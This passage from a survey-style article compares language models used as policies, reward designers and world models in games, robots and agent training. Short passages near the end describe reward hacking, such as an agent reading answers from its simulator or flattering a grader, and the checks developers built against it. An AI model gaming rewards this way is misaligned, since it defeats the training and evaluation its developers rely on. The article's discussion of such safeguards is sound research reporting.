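The main confound is that the agents trained in the environment, while GPT-4o relied on its prompt and its weights stayed fixed. The experiment therefore compares a language model's knowledge alone with its knowledge plus many episodes of trial and error. Since human-designed rewards led to similar scores, much of the gap probably comes from the training. GPT-4o had the advantage in other respects, since it was the more capable model and had more elaborate prompts. The result supports using a language model as reward designer when an agent can practise, but it doesn't show that language models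 contain more knowledge about rewards than about actions.

Klissarov and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o chose poor actions because it couldn't predict their effects. To test whether language models can make such predictions, they showed a model an observation and an action and asked it to pick the real next observation over a random one. In a second test, the model saw two successive observations and had to pick the action taken between them. Guessing would be right half the time, and the model did relatively poorly on both. When it had to write out the next observation, it was right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack.

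These tests only partly explain the policy's failures. NetHack is so random that even an expert player often cannot predict exactly what will happen. For Wordle, Klissarov and colleagues concluded that the failures must also have a cause other than weak knowledge of how the game works.

Judging progress can be easier than predicting it. In Wordle, the reward learned from preferences correlated almost perfectly with the value function of a near-optimal program. But the correlation became very poor when the researchers changed the meaning of the colours that mark right and wrong letters. A language model used as a reward designer also needs knowledge of the rules, even though it doesn't have to predict what happens next.

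In NetHack, the researchers divided the reward by a count of repeated observations to encourage exploration, as in Motif. They could replace the count with a prompt that discouraged repetition, but only if the language model compared whole sequences of observations and kept judging new behaviour during training. Performance collapsed when the model made all its judgments in advance.

Klissarov and colleagues compared the roles after fine-tuning. In a task where a robot sweeps an object into a hole, preference rewards from the original PaliGemma led to a success rate of only 15%. Training PaliGemma on about 100 captioned images of the task raised that rate substantially and barely affected the model's scores on general image-and-text tests. They also trained PaliGemma to copy an expert's actions. This can improve the policy, but any significant improvement came with a near-total loss of the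 model's other abilities. The comparison covers a single task, but it suggests a reason to prefer the reward role when a developer needs the same model for other work.

### Four uses of a language model in one text game

*PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of roles on Detective, a text adventure in which the player investigates a murder. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, and the environment lists the valid commands at each step. The comparison included the paper's own hybrid system, also called PriorZero, which builds on UniZero. UniZero encodes each observation as a vector, learns to predict the next vector and reward, and plans with MCTS.

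| Use of the language model | Model | Set-up | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Scores each valid command and takes the best | Stayed low |
| Fine-tuned policy | Same starting policy | Trains with PPO on the game's rewards | Stayed low |
| Dynamics model | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Replaces the network inside UniZero that predicts the next vector | Stayed low |
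| Text encoder | Qwen3, 4 billion, frozen | Turns observations into vectors for UniZero | Rose steadily, then levelled off |
| PriorZero | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Suggests commands to UniZero's search | Highest |

The language model in the third row received vectors for observations and actions, and predicted another vector. Its inputs and outputs contained no descriptions of rooms, so it could make little use of what it had learned from text, and the result does not test a language model as a text simulator. It was also by far the smallest model in the comparison. Its failure is evidence against putting a pretrained language model inside this kind of network, but not against prompted world models such as RAP's.

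The text encoder's better result is also hard to credit to the language model. UniZero did the learning and planning in that version, and ordinary UniZero with a small text encoder also improves quickly on Detective.

The fine-tuned policy may have had too little training. A full PriorZero run on one of these games takes about 50,000 environment steps, whereas GLAM needed 250,000 steps to reach 80% success in its grid world. Xiong and colleagues also ran the failed variants with a single random seed, because preliminary runs had shown that they didn't work. One seed is enough to show a large gap, but not to rank the three failed variants against each other.

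PriorZero itself combines a language model as policy with a separate world model. At each step, UniZero's network gives a probability π_WM(a) for each action, and the language model gives its own probability π_LLM(a) after writing a short analysis of the situation. The search starts from a weighted average:

P_root(a) = (1 − α) π_WM(a) + α π_LLM(a)

Xiong and colleagues set α to 0.5, which weights the two models' probabilities equally. In one example, the agent had been walking back and forth between a hallway and a closet to the north. UniZero's network still assigned north a probability of 0.59 and west 0.24. The language model, which had the history in its prompt, assigned west 0.95 and north 0.02. The average was 0.595 for west and 0.305 for north, so the search initially favoured west, the way out.

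The search uses the average only at the root of its tree, which represents the real current situation. Every deeper node is a vector predicted by the world model, with no text for the language model to read, so the search uses π_WM alone there. This also saves computation, since the language model evaluates the commands once per real step instead of at every simulated one.

The search uses the probabilities only to choose which branches to explore first. The world model's predicted rewards and values then determine which branches receive the most visits, and so which action the agent takes.

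The world model also helps train the language model. After every 2,000 updates to the world model, the system makes 200 PPO updates to the language model, using the advantage

Aₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ) − V(sₜ)

The advantage estimate adds the real rewards from the next n steps to the world model's value for the state that follows, then subtracts its value for the current state. A good command can therefore earn credit long before the game ends. This method works only once the values are reasonably accurate. When Xiong and colleagues updated the language model from the start of training, performance collapsed in Zork1, the longest of their four games.

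In comparisons using three seeds, PriorZero finished ahead of UniZero in Detective and Zork1 and reached high scores sooner in the other two games. A frozen language model gave useful suggestions early in training but later limited the system's performance. When Xiong and colleagues removed the search, performance collapsed in both games they tested.

Their cleanest comparison of roles tests the same fine-tuned language model with and without the world model on 18 grid tasks in BabyAI. On easy tasks with one object, the language model alone scored at least 0.87 out of 1. On several tasks with mazes, distant objects or hidden objects, it scored about zero alone, while the full system scored at least 0.90. Both setups use the same weights, so the difference comes from the search and its world model.

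The language model contributed less on average. PriorZero averaged 0.82 across the 18 tasks, and UniZero averaged 0.79. Much of this gain came from one task with instructions about relative locations, such as "to the left of". UniZero scored zero on that task, and PriorZero scored 0.96.

### A written game model against direct play

The world model in PriorZero learns from experience. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the world model as a Python program. They then compared a planner that used this program with Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing every move itself, so the language model was equally strong on both sides.

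Both players received the game's rules in words and five recorded games of random play. For the first player, their system worked as follows:

1. Gemini writes functions for the legal moves, the next state, the reward and the end of the game.
2. The system turns the recorded games into tests and returns any errors to Gemini, which revises the program. This continues until every test passes or Gemini has used up its calls.
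3. During a match, MCTS runs 1,000 simulations in the program before each move.

Players can't see all the cards in games such as poker, so for these games Gemini also writes a function that guesses the hidden cards from what a player has seen. The planner samples from these guesses before it simulates.

The tests covered ten games, four of which the researchers invented so that Gemini couldn't have seen them in training. By their count, the planner beat or matched direct play in nine. However, a player forfeited if it made an illegal move or took too long, and the arena didn't tell players which moves were legal. For the seven games with simple wins and losses, the table combines 100 matches in which the planner moved first and 100 in which it moved second.

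| Game | Planner's wins | Draws | Planner's losses | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Chess variant (new) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Connect four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe variant (new) | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Quadranto (new) | 166 | 8 | 26 | 16 |
| Hand of war (new) | 68 | 14 | 118 | 16 |

In backgammon and the chess variant, the comparison mostly measures whether Gemini could produce a legal move. Connect four and the tic-tac-toe variant are better evidence for the written world model, because Gemini almost always played legally and still lost. The planner also did much better than Gemini in Bargaining, a negotiation game with almost no forfeits.

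Gin rummy is counted as one of the nine successes but shouldn't be. Gemini forfeited at least 99% of its gin rummy games. The planner's program predicted many transitions incorrectly, and the planner lost on average to a player that chose legal moves at random.

The planner was defeated in only one game, the card game Hand of war. It lost to both Gemini and the random player, even though the program predicted 98% of transitions correctly in tests on new games. The planner forfeited in 50 of its 118 losses to Gemini. It did better, with 95 wins and 67 losses, when Gemini had to write the program without seeing the hidden cards in the recorded games. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that this let Gemini represent the game more simply.

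### Legal moves without a world model

A developer can prevent illegal moves without simulating the game. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (*AutoHarness*, 2026) noted that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition. They had Flash write a wrapper program to block such moves and correct it using feedback from the environment. The program eliminated illegal moves in 145 text games, and Flash then outperformed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

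This suggests that part of the advantage in Lehrach and colleagues' results comes from the list of legal moves rather than from looking ahead. A fairer test would give the direct player the same list.

Lou and colleagues also had Flash write the whole policy as a program. On 16 one-player games, this program earned a higher average reward than Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.2 did when choosing each move, even with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. All three models had the same role and Flash is the weakest, so whether a model writes a program in advance or answers at every step can matter more than its strength. However, the program benefited from feedback during development, as the agents in Klissarov and colleagues' study did during training.

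### Searching the written model or training in it

Code world models can also serve as practice environments. Lehrach and colleagues trained PPO policies in them for ten million steps against an opponent that moved at random. These policies need no search during a match, so they play much faster.

In Connect four, this policy beat Gemini in 92 of 100 games when it moved first but won only two when it moved second. The planner, using the same kind of program, beat it in all 200 games. One likely reason is that a random opponent rarely takes advantage of mistakes. The trained policy beat the planner in Bargaining and Hand of war, so search isn't always the better use of a written model. Search may be more sensitive to errors in the guesses about hidden cards, though the experiment didn't test this separately.

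### When the written model passes its tests and still loses

Aguilar Martín (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4 models in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*. In Connect Four, the planner with a written world model beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1, so the advantage isn't limited to Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the language model calls in the study cost about $2.

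Aguilar Martín mainly studied whether the usual test is good enough. As with Gemini, the system accepted a program once it predicted every transition in a sample of random games. The experiment used a small war game with an added rule that the side with more pieces left wins if the game reaches its length limit. This rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners.

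A program without the rule could pass the test perfectly, and it was right about more than 98% of the states that its planner visited. But a planner using it scored 40.4% against a planner with the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both had the true rules. These figures come from 4,800 games with a hand-edited program that plays like the one the language model wrote. Tests with the language model's own program confirmed the effect.

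The expected harm from a rule that the test misses is

harm = c × (1 − r)ᴺ

where c is the drop in score from playing without the rule, r is the chance that a random game triggers it, and N is the number of games in the test. Here c is 0.091 and r is 0.025. With five test games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, the test would miss the rule 88% of the time and the expected harm would be 0.08. With 200 games, it would miss the rule less than 1% of the time.

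However, language models can't always fix a program that fails a test. They correctly turned written rules into code, but they didn't work out the missing rule from recorded transitions, even when Aguilar Martín selected examples that showed it. This conflicts with the idea behind WorldCoder, which learns rules by correcting its program after wrong predictions. The results may differ because the rule that a door needs a key is much easier to infer than a tiebreak rule at the end of a long game.

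Testing on games played by a competent planner is more efficient than testing on random games. In another game, a program contained an error that 8,156 checks from random games had missed. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game from a trusted planner exposed the error. This method requires a planner that already has the true rules, or at least access to the real game.

### Writing the policy from source code

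If someone has already written the world model, a language model can read it and write a policy directly. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave Codex, a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the source code of each environment. The agent studied the rules, wrote a program that chooses actions, then tested and revised it in the environment, using up to 1,600 episodes. The finished program ran without the language model and received the same observations as conventional agents.

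A person can read the rules in the programs. In one StarCraft battle, for example, a long-range unit retreats when an enemy close-combat unit comes within 2.8 map units and otherwise attacks. The short-range units all rank targets by the same formula, so they tend to attack the same enemy without communicating.

The first tests covered 16 tasks in four groups: StarCraft battles, coordination between simple moving agents, MiniGrid puzzles, and physical control such as landing a spacecraft. The programs beat the model-free baseline on all but one task, a battle between eight units and nine, which they won 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the baseline. DreamerV3, which trains a policy inside a learned world model, did better on both two-legged walking tasks.

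The programs also needed far fewer steps to reach a fixed level of performance. The table shows some of the results, averaged over successful runs.

| Task | Model-free baseline | Model-based baseline | Program written from source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | Not reached | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| Four rooms | Not reached | 3,100,000 | 3,651 |
| StarCraft, 3 units against 5 | 1,617,569 | 1,821,847 | 19,409 |
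| Spacecraft landing, no wind | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| Two-legged walking | 633,333 | 2,166,667 | 529,773 |

Some of the baselines were weak. On DoorKey, the model-free baseline was DQN, which never succeeded in ten million steps, whereas the PPO policy that Monteiro and colleagues trained on a grid of the same size solved most episodes after two million. The comparison with DreamerV3, in which the program needed less than 0.5% as many steps, is more informative. In two-legged walking, however, the program needed only 16% fewer steps than the model-free baseline, which suggests that reading the rules helps much less when success depends on finely tuned movement.

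As with TWOSOME, counting steps leaves out the compute needed to run the language model, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge but don't include in the comparison.

In a second set of tests, the agent had only recorded data and couldn't try its programs. The table compares average scores by type of task, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The best baseline is the conventional method with the highest average for that type.

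| Type of task | Best baseline | Program written from source code |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a ball through a maze | 62.0 | 176.9 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze | 63.0 | 71.7 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 54.4 | 90.2 |
| Running and hopping (MuJoCo locomotion) | 80.6 | 59.9 |
| Handling objects with a robot hand (Adroit) | 34.8 | 17.4 |

The programs did well on tasks where the agent had to find a route or complete steps in order, and badly on tasks where it had to coordinate many joints precisely. On BabyAI's instruction-following tasks, the programs succeeded at least 95% of the time, while the best baseline averaged 65%. With no recorded data, the programs succeeded in every test episode. In one hopping task with mixed-quality data, the program scored 25.5 and the best baseline scored 95.0.

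### How much the source code helped

Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 online tasks without giving the agent the source code. The agent still had a task description and the interface documentation, and it could test its programs. Access to the source code improved the average score on eight tasks, lowered it on three and made no difference on five. The agent reached 100% on all four MiniGrid tasks either way.

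The step counts on DoorKey don't show that reading the rules was essential, because GPT-6 Astra could probably work out a solution from general knowledge and a few tests. It may also have seen MiniGrid's public code in training.

The source code did help in smaller ways. In the four-room puzzle, the agent learned from the code that each internal wall has exactly one opening, and its program could infer parts of the map it hadn't seen. The program took 28.4 actions on average, compared with 34.4 without the source code. In two-legged walking, the average score rose from 236 to 296 and results varied much less between runs.

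Access to the source code helped most when the agent couldn't experiment. On a set of kitchen recordings with few complete successes, the share of episodes with all four tasks finished rose from 3% without the code to 92% with it. The recorded rewards showed that the robot had completed a task but not which object it had moved into place. The source code contained the exact conditions for success, so the agent could label the recordings correctly.

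### Sparse rewards, restricted views and new layouts

Zhang and colleagues then removed the intermediate rewards from several environments and the source code. The model-free agents no longer won any of the four StarCraft battles, while the written programs still won every episode in three of them and 56% of episodes in the fourth. One would expect this if the agent that writes the programs bases its strategies on the rules instead of the reward.

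The programs did much worse when the observations changed. When the view in DoorKey shrank from 7 × 7 cells to 5 × 5, the success rate fell from 100% to zero because the program was written for a different format. The coding agent fixed this in one revision, without trying the program again. In the battle of eight units against nine, a shorter field of view cut the win rate from 85% to 4%, and a revision lowered it to 2%. A conventional agent won 95% of these battles.

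Revisions also worked for new MiniGrid layouts, raising success rates to 100% from as low as 15%. They worked less well for battles of different sizes. A revised program won 94% of battles with ten units against eleven, but 14% with five against six and none with 27 against 30. The agent evidently could not find good tactics for these battles just by reading the new rules, and it had no chance to test its revision.

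### Model strength, task or access to rules

In nearly all these comparisons, a frozen language model that picked each action did worse than a system that added training, search or testing. The short web tasks are the clearest exception. The table lists what else the better method had.

| Comparison | Better method | Advantage besides the role |
|---|---|---|
| Klissarov and colleagues, most domains | Agent trained on preference rewards | Practice in the environment |
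| Xiong and colleagues, BabyAI | Language model plus world model | Search at every step |
| Lehrach and colleagues, most games | Code world model plus planner | 1,000 simulations per move and a list of legal moves |
| Lou and colleagues, one-player games | Policy program | Feedback while writing the program |
| Zhang and colleagues, online tasks | Policy program, compared with conventional agents | Pretrained knowledge and access to the rules |

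The first four rows are consistent evidence that extra computation or feedback helps, but weak evidence that any one role is best. Zhang and colleagues' result doesn't contradict them, even though the language model wrote a policy. Their agent had hundreds of practice episodes, and they compared it with conventional agents rather than with GPT-6 Astra choosing each move. They also didn't run a planner on the same source code, so it is unclear whether writing a policy is better than searching when the rules are available.

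Access to rules explains much of the apparent disagreement between the studies about whether language models understand how environments work. Lehrach and colleagues gave Gemini the written rules and had it correct its program against recorded games, and they obtained nearly perfect programs for all five games that had no hidden information. Klissarov and colleagues tested what a model could predict without that help and found weak predictions. Aguilar Martín's results support this explanation, because much newer models still failed to infer a rule that was missing from the text.

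Model strength probably explains more of the difference between the policies. Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters failed on several BabyAI tasks without search, while programs by GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every BabyAI task that Zhang and colleagues tried. The two studies used different levels, actions and amounts of feedback, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Lou and colleagues' results also show that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one if it writes a program. Having GPT-6 Astra choose each action on these tasks would show how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from writing and testing code.

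Performance depends on the type of task even when the model is strong and has full access to the rules. Zhang and colleagues' agent had the most trouble with running, hopping and handling objects, even when it had the source code. Eureka's reward programs led to good control of simulated robot hands because PPO learned the movements. No study has yet compared a reward program with a policy program written by the same language model on such a task, using the same number of simulator steps.

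## Evidence from systems in use

The comparisons so far mostly counted environment steps and successes, with no limit on how long the language model could take. Outside an experiment, a robot has to keep moving while the model computes, and every call costs money.

### Time and cost per call

A robot controller that runs at 50 Hz makes a decision every 20 milliseconds. If a call to a language model takes one second, the controller would miss 50 decisions while waiting for one answer, so the model can't set every motor command, however good its choices are.

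*Gemini Robotics* (2025), a Google DeepMind report on a model that controls robots, gives a measured delay for comparison. The developers cut the model's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. The table applies both delays to each role, assuming the calls run one after another.

| Use of the language model | Calls | At 1 second per call | At 160 milliseconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|
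| Policy, choosing each action | 1 per decision | 1 second | 0.16 seconds |
| Reward designer, scoring 2 million steps | 2,000,000 in all | 23 days | 3.7 days |
| Reward designer, scoring 4,000 episodes of 500 steps | 4,000 in all | 67 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Reward designer, writing five rounds of 16 programs | 80 in all | 80 seconds | 13 seconds |
| World model, simulating 50 steps | 50 per decision | 50 seconds | 8 seconds |
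| Code world model, simulating 50 steps | None per decision | None | None |

Writing a program takes longer than giving a score. But even at a minute per program, the 80 calls would take 80 minutes, and training a policy on each program would normally take much longer.

Running 100 copies of the language model in parallel would cut the 23 days to under six hours, but it wouldn't lower the bill. If each call uses 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, scoring two million steps costs $2,000. At the same price, writing 80 reward programs of 5,000 tokens each costs 40 cents.

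Even at 160 milliseconds, the policy is eight times too slow for a 50 Hz controller, and the search is 400 times too slow. A code world model avoids the problem. If the program predicts a step in 0.1 milliseconds, 50 steps take 5 milliseconds, well within the controller's 20-millisecond limit.

The 160-millisecond figure is also for a distilled model, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers would take longer. That delay is usually acceptable when using a web page or playing a board game, so the number of calls in those tasks mainly affects cost.

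### Slow planners and fast controllers

The Gemini Robotics model has two parts. A large model in the cloud interprets the camera images and the instruction, and a small decoder on the robot's computer turns the result into movements. Each pass takes about 250 milliseconds from image to action, but it produces several actions, so the robot still acts at an effective rate of 50 Hz.

At that rate, the robot uses 12.5 actions in 250 milliseconds. If the system starts on the next chunk as soon as one arrives, each chunk must contain at least 13 actions. The last action is then based on an image about half a second old. The control rate therefore makes the movement smooth, but the robot responds to something new more slowly than that rate suggests.

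Without further task-specific training, the model succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of 20 tasks, which included folding clothes and opening a glasses case. These tasks came from its training data, thousands of hours of recordings of people operating robots remotely. Some tasks that need very precise movements, such as inserting a shoelace, remained difficult.

Google DeepMind also tested a related model, Gemini Robotics-ER, that had no training on robot actions. It controlled the robot by writing code that called functions to move and close the grippers, and it received new images during the task. It succeeded in 53% of attempts on seven simulated tasks and 25% on three real ones. The only task in both sets was passing a banana from one gripper to the other, which succeeded in 54% of attempts in simulation and 30% on the real robot.

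When the prompt contained ten demonstrations and the model wrote gripper positions instead of code, average success on the real robot rose from 25% to 65%, and success at folding a dress rose from 0% to 56%. The developers attribute the earlier failures on the dress mostly to imprecise grasps. Each real task had only nine or ten trials, but the results are consistent with the trouble GPT-6 Astra's written policies had with finely coordinated movement.

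*Helix*, a report from the humanoid robot company Figure, describes a similar division with both parts on the robot. A vision-language model with seven billion parameters runs seven to nine times per second, each time updating a vector that represents the intended behaviour. A controller with 80 million parameters reads the latest vector and a fresh camera image, and sets the position of the upper body 200 times per second. It therefore acts 22 to 29 times per update, without waiting for the next one.

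The delay could still cause errors if the controller had learned from perfectly synchronized data. Figure therefore trained it with the larger model's input shifted to match the real delay. A fixed shift suits a computer inside the robot, but network delays vary. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) proposes training with random delays so that the onboard controller learns to combine old plans from the cloud with current images.

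According to eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*, a later version extends the 200 Hz control to the whole body and adds a third layer that replaces more than 109,000 lines of code.

Figure says that its robots picked up thousands of unfamiliar objects, but it gives no success rate, so its claim can't be compared with Google DeepMind's results.

### How much the planner contributes

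SayCan's language model chose from a fixed list of skills. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the planner instead sends instructions in ordinary language to an action model. If the user asks the robot to pack for a trip to London, the planner can look up the weather forecast and then send an instruction to pack the rain jacket. It also monitors each subtask and sends the next instruction when the subtask ends.

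Google DeepMind tested this design on eight long tasks with real robots. The action model alone, which can also do some planning, had progress scores of up to 44%, while the full system often scored near 80%. A progress score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, so these figures are not success rates.

The developers also changed only the planner, replacing Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 with the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the failure rates for subtasks.

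| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Subtask ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model didn't complete the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for almost three quarters of the improvement. The action model was the same in both systems but failed less often in the improved one, perhaps because it received clearer instructions. This is unusually good evidence from a developer, since it isolates one component and includes the reasons the system failed. But it only compares two planners, so it doesn't test whether a language model should plan at all.

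Detecting the end of a subtask also takes time. A two-second delay could let a robot keep pouring after the cup is full. Google DeepMind therefore tested success detection both with unlimited time to answer and with the latest answer available at each moment. Many models took so long that their answers were out of date.

### Rewards and world models for robots

All of these robots use a language model, or a model built from one, as the policy. Gemini Robotics and Helix learned their movements from human demonstrations. Imitation requires no reward function, which may be why these reports contain little about rewards. The clearest public evidence of a language model designing rewards for a physical robot still comes from research such as DrEureka. Success detectors could also provide rewards, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* lists training among their possible uses.

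Of the three roles, the language model as world model has the least public evidence of use in physical control. More than 90% of the test episodes during the development of Gemini Robotics 1.5 ran in simulation, but the simulator was MuJoCo, a conventional physics program. The developers adjusted it until simulated tests ranked models in much the same order as tests on real robots.

None of these robot reports describes a language model that predicts the next physical state while the robot acts. Some robots may still work this way, since there are only a few reports and companies may not disclose it. But there are practical reasons to expect it to be rare. Text describes forces and contact poorly, and a physics simulator can run many steps in the time a language model takes to predict one.

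### Simulated tools and users

Developers have published much more about all three roles in training language model agents that work with software. The model being trained is the policy. Its developers may also use language models to create the environment and grade the results.

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a large simulation of tool use. The developers collected more than 3,000 real tool descriptions and generated over 20,000 more. They then created thousands of agents with different sets of tools, along with tasks and written criteria for success. Language models simulated the users, each with its own personality and communication style.

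A simulator handled the tool calls and kept track of their effects, so later calls could depend on earlier ones. It also introduced some random failures. The report calls the simulator "functionally equivalent to a world model" but doesn't specify whether a language model or ordinary code produced the results.

A judge model then checked each episode against the criteria, and the developers kept only the successful episodes. They used these for supervised fine-tuning, so the judge selected training data rather than supplying a reward. For programming tasks, where realism mattered more, the developers ran real code and checked it with tests.

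*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from another Chinese developer, describes simulated environments that consist of code. A language model agent builds each one as follows:

1. It collects or generates data on a topic, such as hotels and restaurants, and stores the data in a database.
2. It writes functions that serve as tools for searching the database.
3. It proposes a task and writes two programs, one that solves the task using only the tools and another that checks the answer.
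4. It corrects the programs until the solution passes the check, then makes the task harder and repeats the process.

One example task is to plan a three-day trip in which the limits on meals and tickets depend on the price of the hotel. Finding a valid plan requires a long search, but a program can easily check one. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

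Here the language model wrote both the transition function and the reward, and neither needs a language model during training. DreamGym instead queried a language model for every simulated step. In a survey of agent environments, Li and colleagues call the first approach symbolic synthesis and the second neural synthesis.

The written environments also don't have to match an original, unlike a code world model for an existing game. Their usefulness depends on whether skills learned in them transfer to other tools. DeepSeek tested this by training a model with reinforcement learning only on tasks from these environments. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks, while training only on search and programming tasks, which used real tools, brought no improvement on them.

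DeepSeek's result is the most direct evidence in these reports that environments written by a language model can help train a policy. But DeepSeek added the tasks, the simulated tools and the checking programs together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. These environments supplied only about 5% of the roughly 85,000 agent tasks in the report. The rest used real search engines, code repositories and programming tools.

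*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a similar method that starts from technical documents. One agent designs the actions, observations and scoring rules, and another writes the simulator. The developers check that the simulator behaves consistently and does not expose hidden values. The second check prevents a form of reward hacking in which an agent reads the answer from the simulator instead of finding it by experiment.

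### Models as graders

Developers generally use a program to check results when they can. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, received rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For general requests, a language model graded its answers against a rubric, a set of criteria written for each prompt.

Kimi K2 graded its own answers to open-ended requests during reinforcement learning. It compared them in pairs, using rubrics for qualities such as clarity and relevance, and the resulting ranking served as the reward. To keep these judgments accurate, the developers continually trained the grader on tasks with checkable answers. For example, if it favored a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, they could use the known answer to correct it.

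Some of the rubrics were meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer could not open by praising the user or explain why it was a good answer, since both can please a grader without helping the user. The rubrics also discouraged phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favoured a single clear recommendation. *Kimi K2* acknowledges that the model may sometimes sound more certain than it should as a result.

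*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines the roles further by using the policy itself as the grader for tasks that are hard to check. Its developers no longer train a separate reward model to output a number for these tasks, and reinforcement learning improves the policy's judgments as well as its answers. The report states that this makes the scores highly robust and requires few human labels, but gives no measurements with this claim. A model that misses a mistake when writing an answer may also miss it when grading.

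*SIMA 2* (2025) uses Gemini to generate tasks for an agent in three-dimensional virtual worlds and to grade its attempts. Gemini scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The score also reflects whether the agent avoided unnecessary actions. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

The developers adjusted the grading prompt until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. This check is useful at the start, but an improving agent may behave in ways that those videos don't show.

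### What developers report and leave out

The table lists the evidence that each report offers for its simulated environments or graders, as opposed to the finished model.

| Report | Environment | Grader | Evidence for these parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2* | Simulated tools and users; real code | Judge model; the policy itself | None separate from the finished model's scores |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Written environments; real tools | Programs; a model with rubrics | Training on written environments alone |
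| *DeepSeek-V4* | Tasks with rubrics | The policy itself | A claim without measurements |
| *SIMA 2* | Virtual worlds | Gemini | Agreement with a small set of human preferences |
| *K2-Horizon* | Simulators written from documents | Written scoring rules | Checks of consistency and privacy |

You can't tell from a finished model's score which part of its training helped. Kimi K2 scored 66.1% on τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark, and an earlier DeepSeek model scored 48.8%, but the two also differ in architecture, training text and other parts of their training.

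Scores from different reports are even harder to compare. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 80.3% on τ²-Bench, but it reasoned at length before answering, and Kimi K2 did not. DeepSeek also used its own model to play the customers, so the score depends partly on how that model behaves as a customer.

Developers decide which tests to publish, and they have commercial reasons to choose favourable ones. They do disclose some failures, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that its model often checked its work so many times that it reached its limit on text length. But an abandoned reward design or a simulator that taught the wrong skill would rarely appear in a report about a successful model. The robot success rates also come from the developers' own tests, so they don't show how often the robots fail in customers' homes or factories.

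Developers rarely repeat a large training run with one part removed, probably because it is expensive. Small experiments can be more tightly controlled. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test that changes only the grader and keeps the policy, the 1,600 training prompts, the learning algorithm and the final evaluation the same. One grader writes a yes-or-no verdict for each criterion. The other is a frozen model with a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion.

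The choice affects the amount of computation as well as accuracy. If each prompt has eight answers and each answer is judged on ten criteria, one pass through the prompts requires 128,000 verdicts. The classifier can give each verdict without generating text. This experiment used a four-billion-parameter policy and a single random seed, so its results may not hold for a model the size of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.
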